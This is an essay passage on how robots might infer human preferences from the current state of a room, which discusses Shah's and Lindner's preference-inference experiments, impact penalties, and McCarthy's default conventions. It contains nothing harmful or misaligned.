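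These tests show little more than that a state can hold such information. Shah and colleagues wrote the features by hand, gave the robot full knowledge of how each room works, and tuned the balance between task and preferences for every method. The results also depend on T, the assumed length of Alice's stay. If T is too short, the robot learns little. If T is too long, the robot still learns what not to do, but it infers that somebody who picked two apples in 100 steps can't care much for apples.

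The lunch in the four-fluent room would probably confuse this robot, because the method assumes that Alice's plan ends when the robot arrives. If she has just cooked, the uneaten food looks like something she worked for, as the apples did, and the robot could conclude that she wants it to stay uneaten. The problem of interference would then return, because the robot would act on this mistaken inference.

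Shah and colleagues describe a related conflict between the inferred reward, which mostly favours keeping the room as it is, and the task, which requires a change. They suggest splitting Alice's reward into her own task ("go to the black door") and what they call frame conditions ("don't break vases"), and giving the robot only the frame conditions along with its own task. Comparing several people with different goals could reveal the split, since their tasks would differ and the frame conditions would be shared, but they had no method for this yet.

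A sequel, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), moved from small grids to simulated robots, where nobody can list every possible history. It trained networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over.

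They also tried a much cruder rule that rewards the agent for staying similar to the observed state, which is close to a starting-state penalty. When the snapshot came from a cheetah running backwards, the crude rule scored 12,443 and the full method 5,730, against 13,361 for the agent that had produced the snapshot. For balancing a pole, the crude rule scored 6 out of 1,000 and the full method 303. So an agent can do very well by assuming that the present state is good, without inferring anything about the past. But the assumption held in these experiments because every snapshot came from an agent already trained to do the task.

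### When the present state is bad

The state of a real room may not reflect what people want. In the sequel, the researchers mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that looks at the room can't easily tell how clean he would like it to be. They add that in any realistic setting many people act at once and limit what the others can do, so the state need not match what any one of them wants. A shared kitchen can be filthy even though everyone who uses it would prefer it clean.

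If the four-fluent room starts at 0,0,1,1, with the vase already broken, the law of inertia predicts that the shards will still be there tomorrow, as reliably as it predicted that the intact vase would stay intact. But a penalty that compares "vase intact" with its value at the start or under inaction now applies when the robot mends the vase. A robot that infers preferences may conclude that Alice doesn't mind broken vases and take less care of the next one. Lindner and colleagues give a larger example, in which the AI system at the chemical plant finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. The system should do this, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

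A robot can also draw the wrong conclusion from a good state. Shah and colleagues point out that people need oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there despite what people do, not because of it. Their method infers preferences from traces of human effort, so it would find no preference for oxygen. They consider this unimportant for household robots but possibly important for more capable systems. A plain penalty on change would protect the oxygen.

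One reply is that things often stay as they are because people want them that way. The vase has lasted for years partly because everyone in the house walks round it. If nobody cared, it would have broken long ago, and a prediction that vases stay whole would be a poor one. Inertia is reliable for objects that people look after because their present state suits somebody. This link between lasting and being good fails for things that last without any care, such as shards under a cupboard, and for things that people want to change but can't.

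McCarthy's 1984 draft contains a stronger reply. He lists seven uses of default reasoning, and several have nothing to do with what usually happens. One is a convention for communication. Suppose a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. The customer needn't pay, even if nobody mentioned that the bird could fly, because anyone whose bird can't fly is expected to say so. For the same reason, if the builder puts a top on a cage meant for a penguin, the customer can't complain about the wasted money. McCarthy notes that the convention doesn't depend on most birds being able to fly. If most birds that people order cages for couldn't, it would be inefficient but not incorrect.

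In the room, the convention is that when Alice asks for the box, she would mention the vase if she wanted anything done to it. This doesn't depend on vases rarely changing or on the vase being good where it is, so the convention still holds when the status quo is bad. If Alice wants the shards swept up, she can say so. Until she does, a robot that leaves them alone has understood her correctly, even if she hates the sight of them.

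This is probably the closest the two defaults come to each other, but McCarthy's example shows a limit to the similarity. The builder who leaves the top off the cage has also done nothing that the customer didn't ask for. He is at fault because builder, customer and judge all know what cages are for, and that shared knowledge determines what the request implies about things it doesn't mention. For the same reason, a robot sent to the store is expected to leave the vase alone but close the front door behind it, even if its instructions mention neither.
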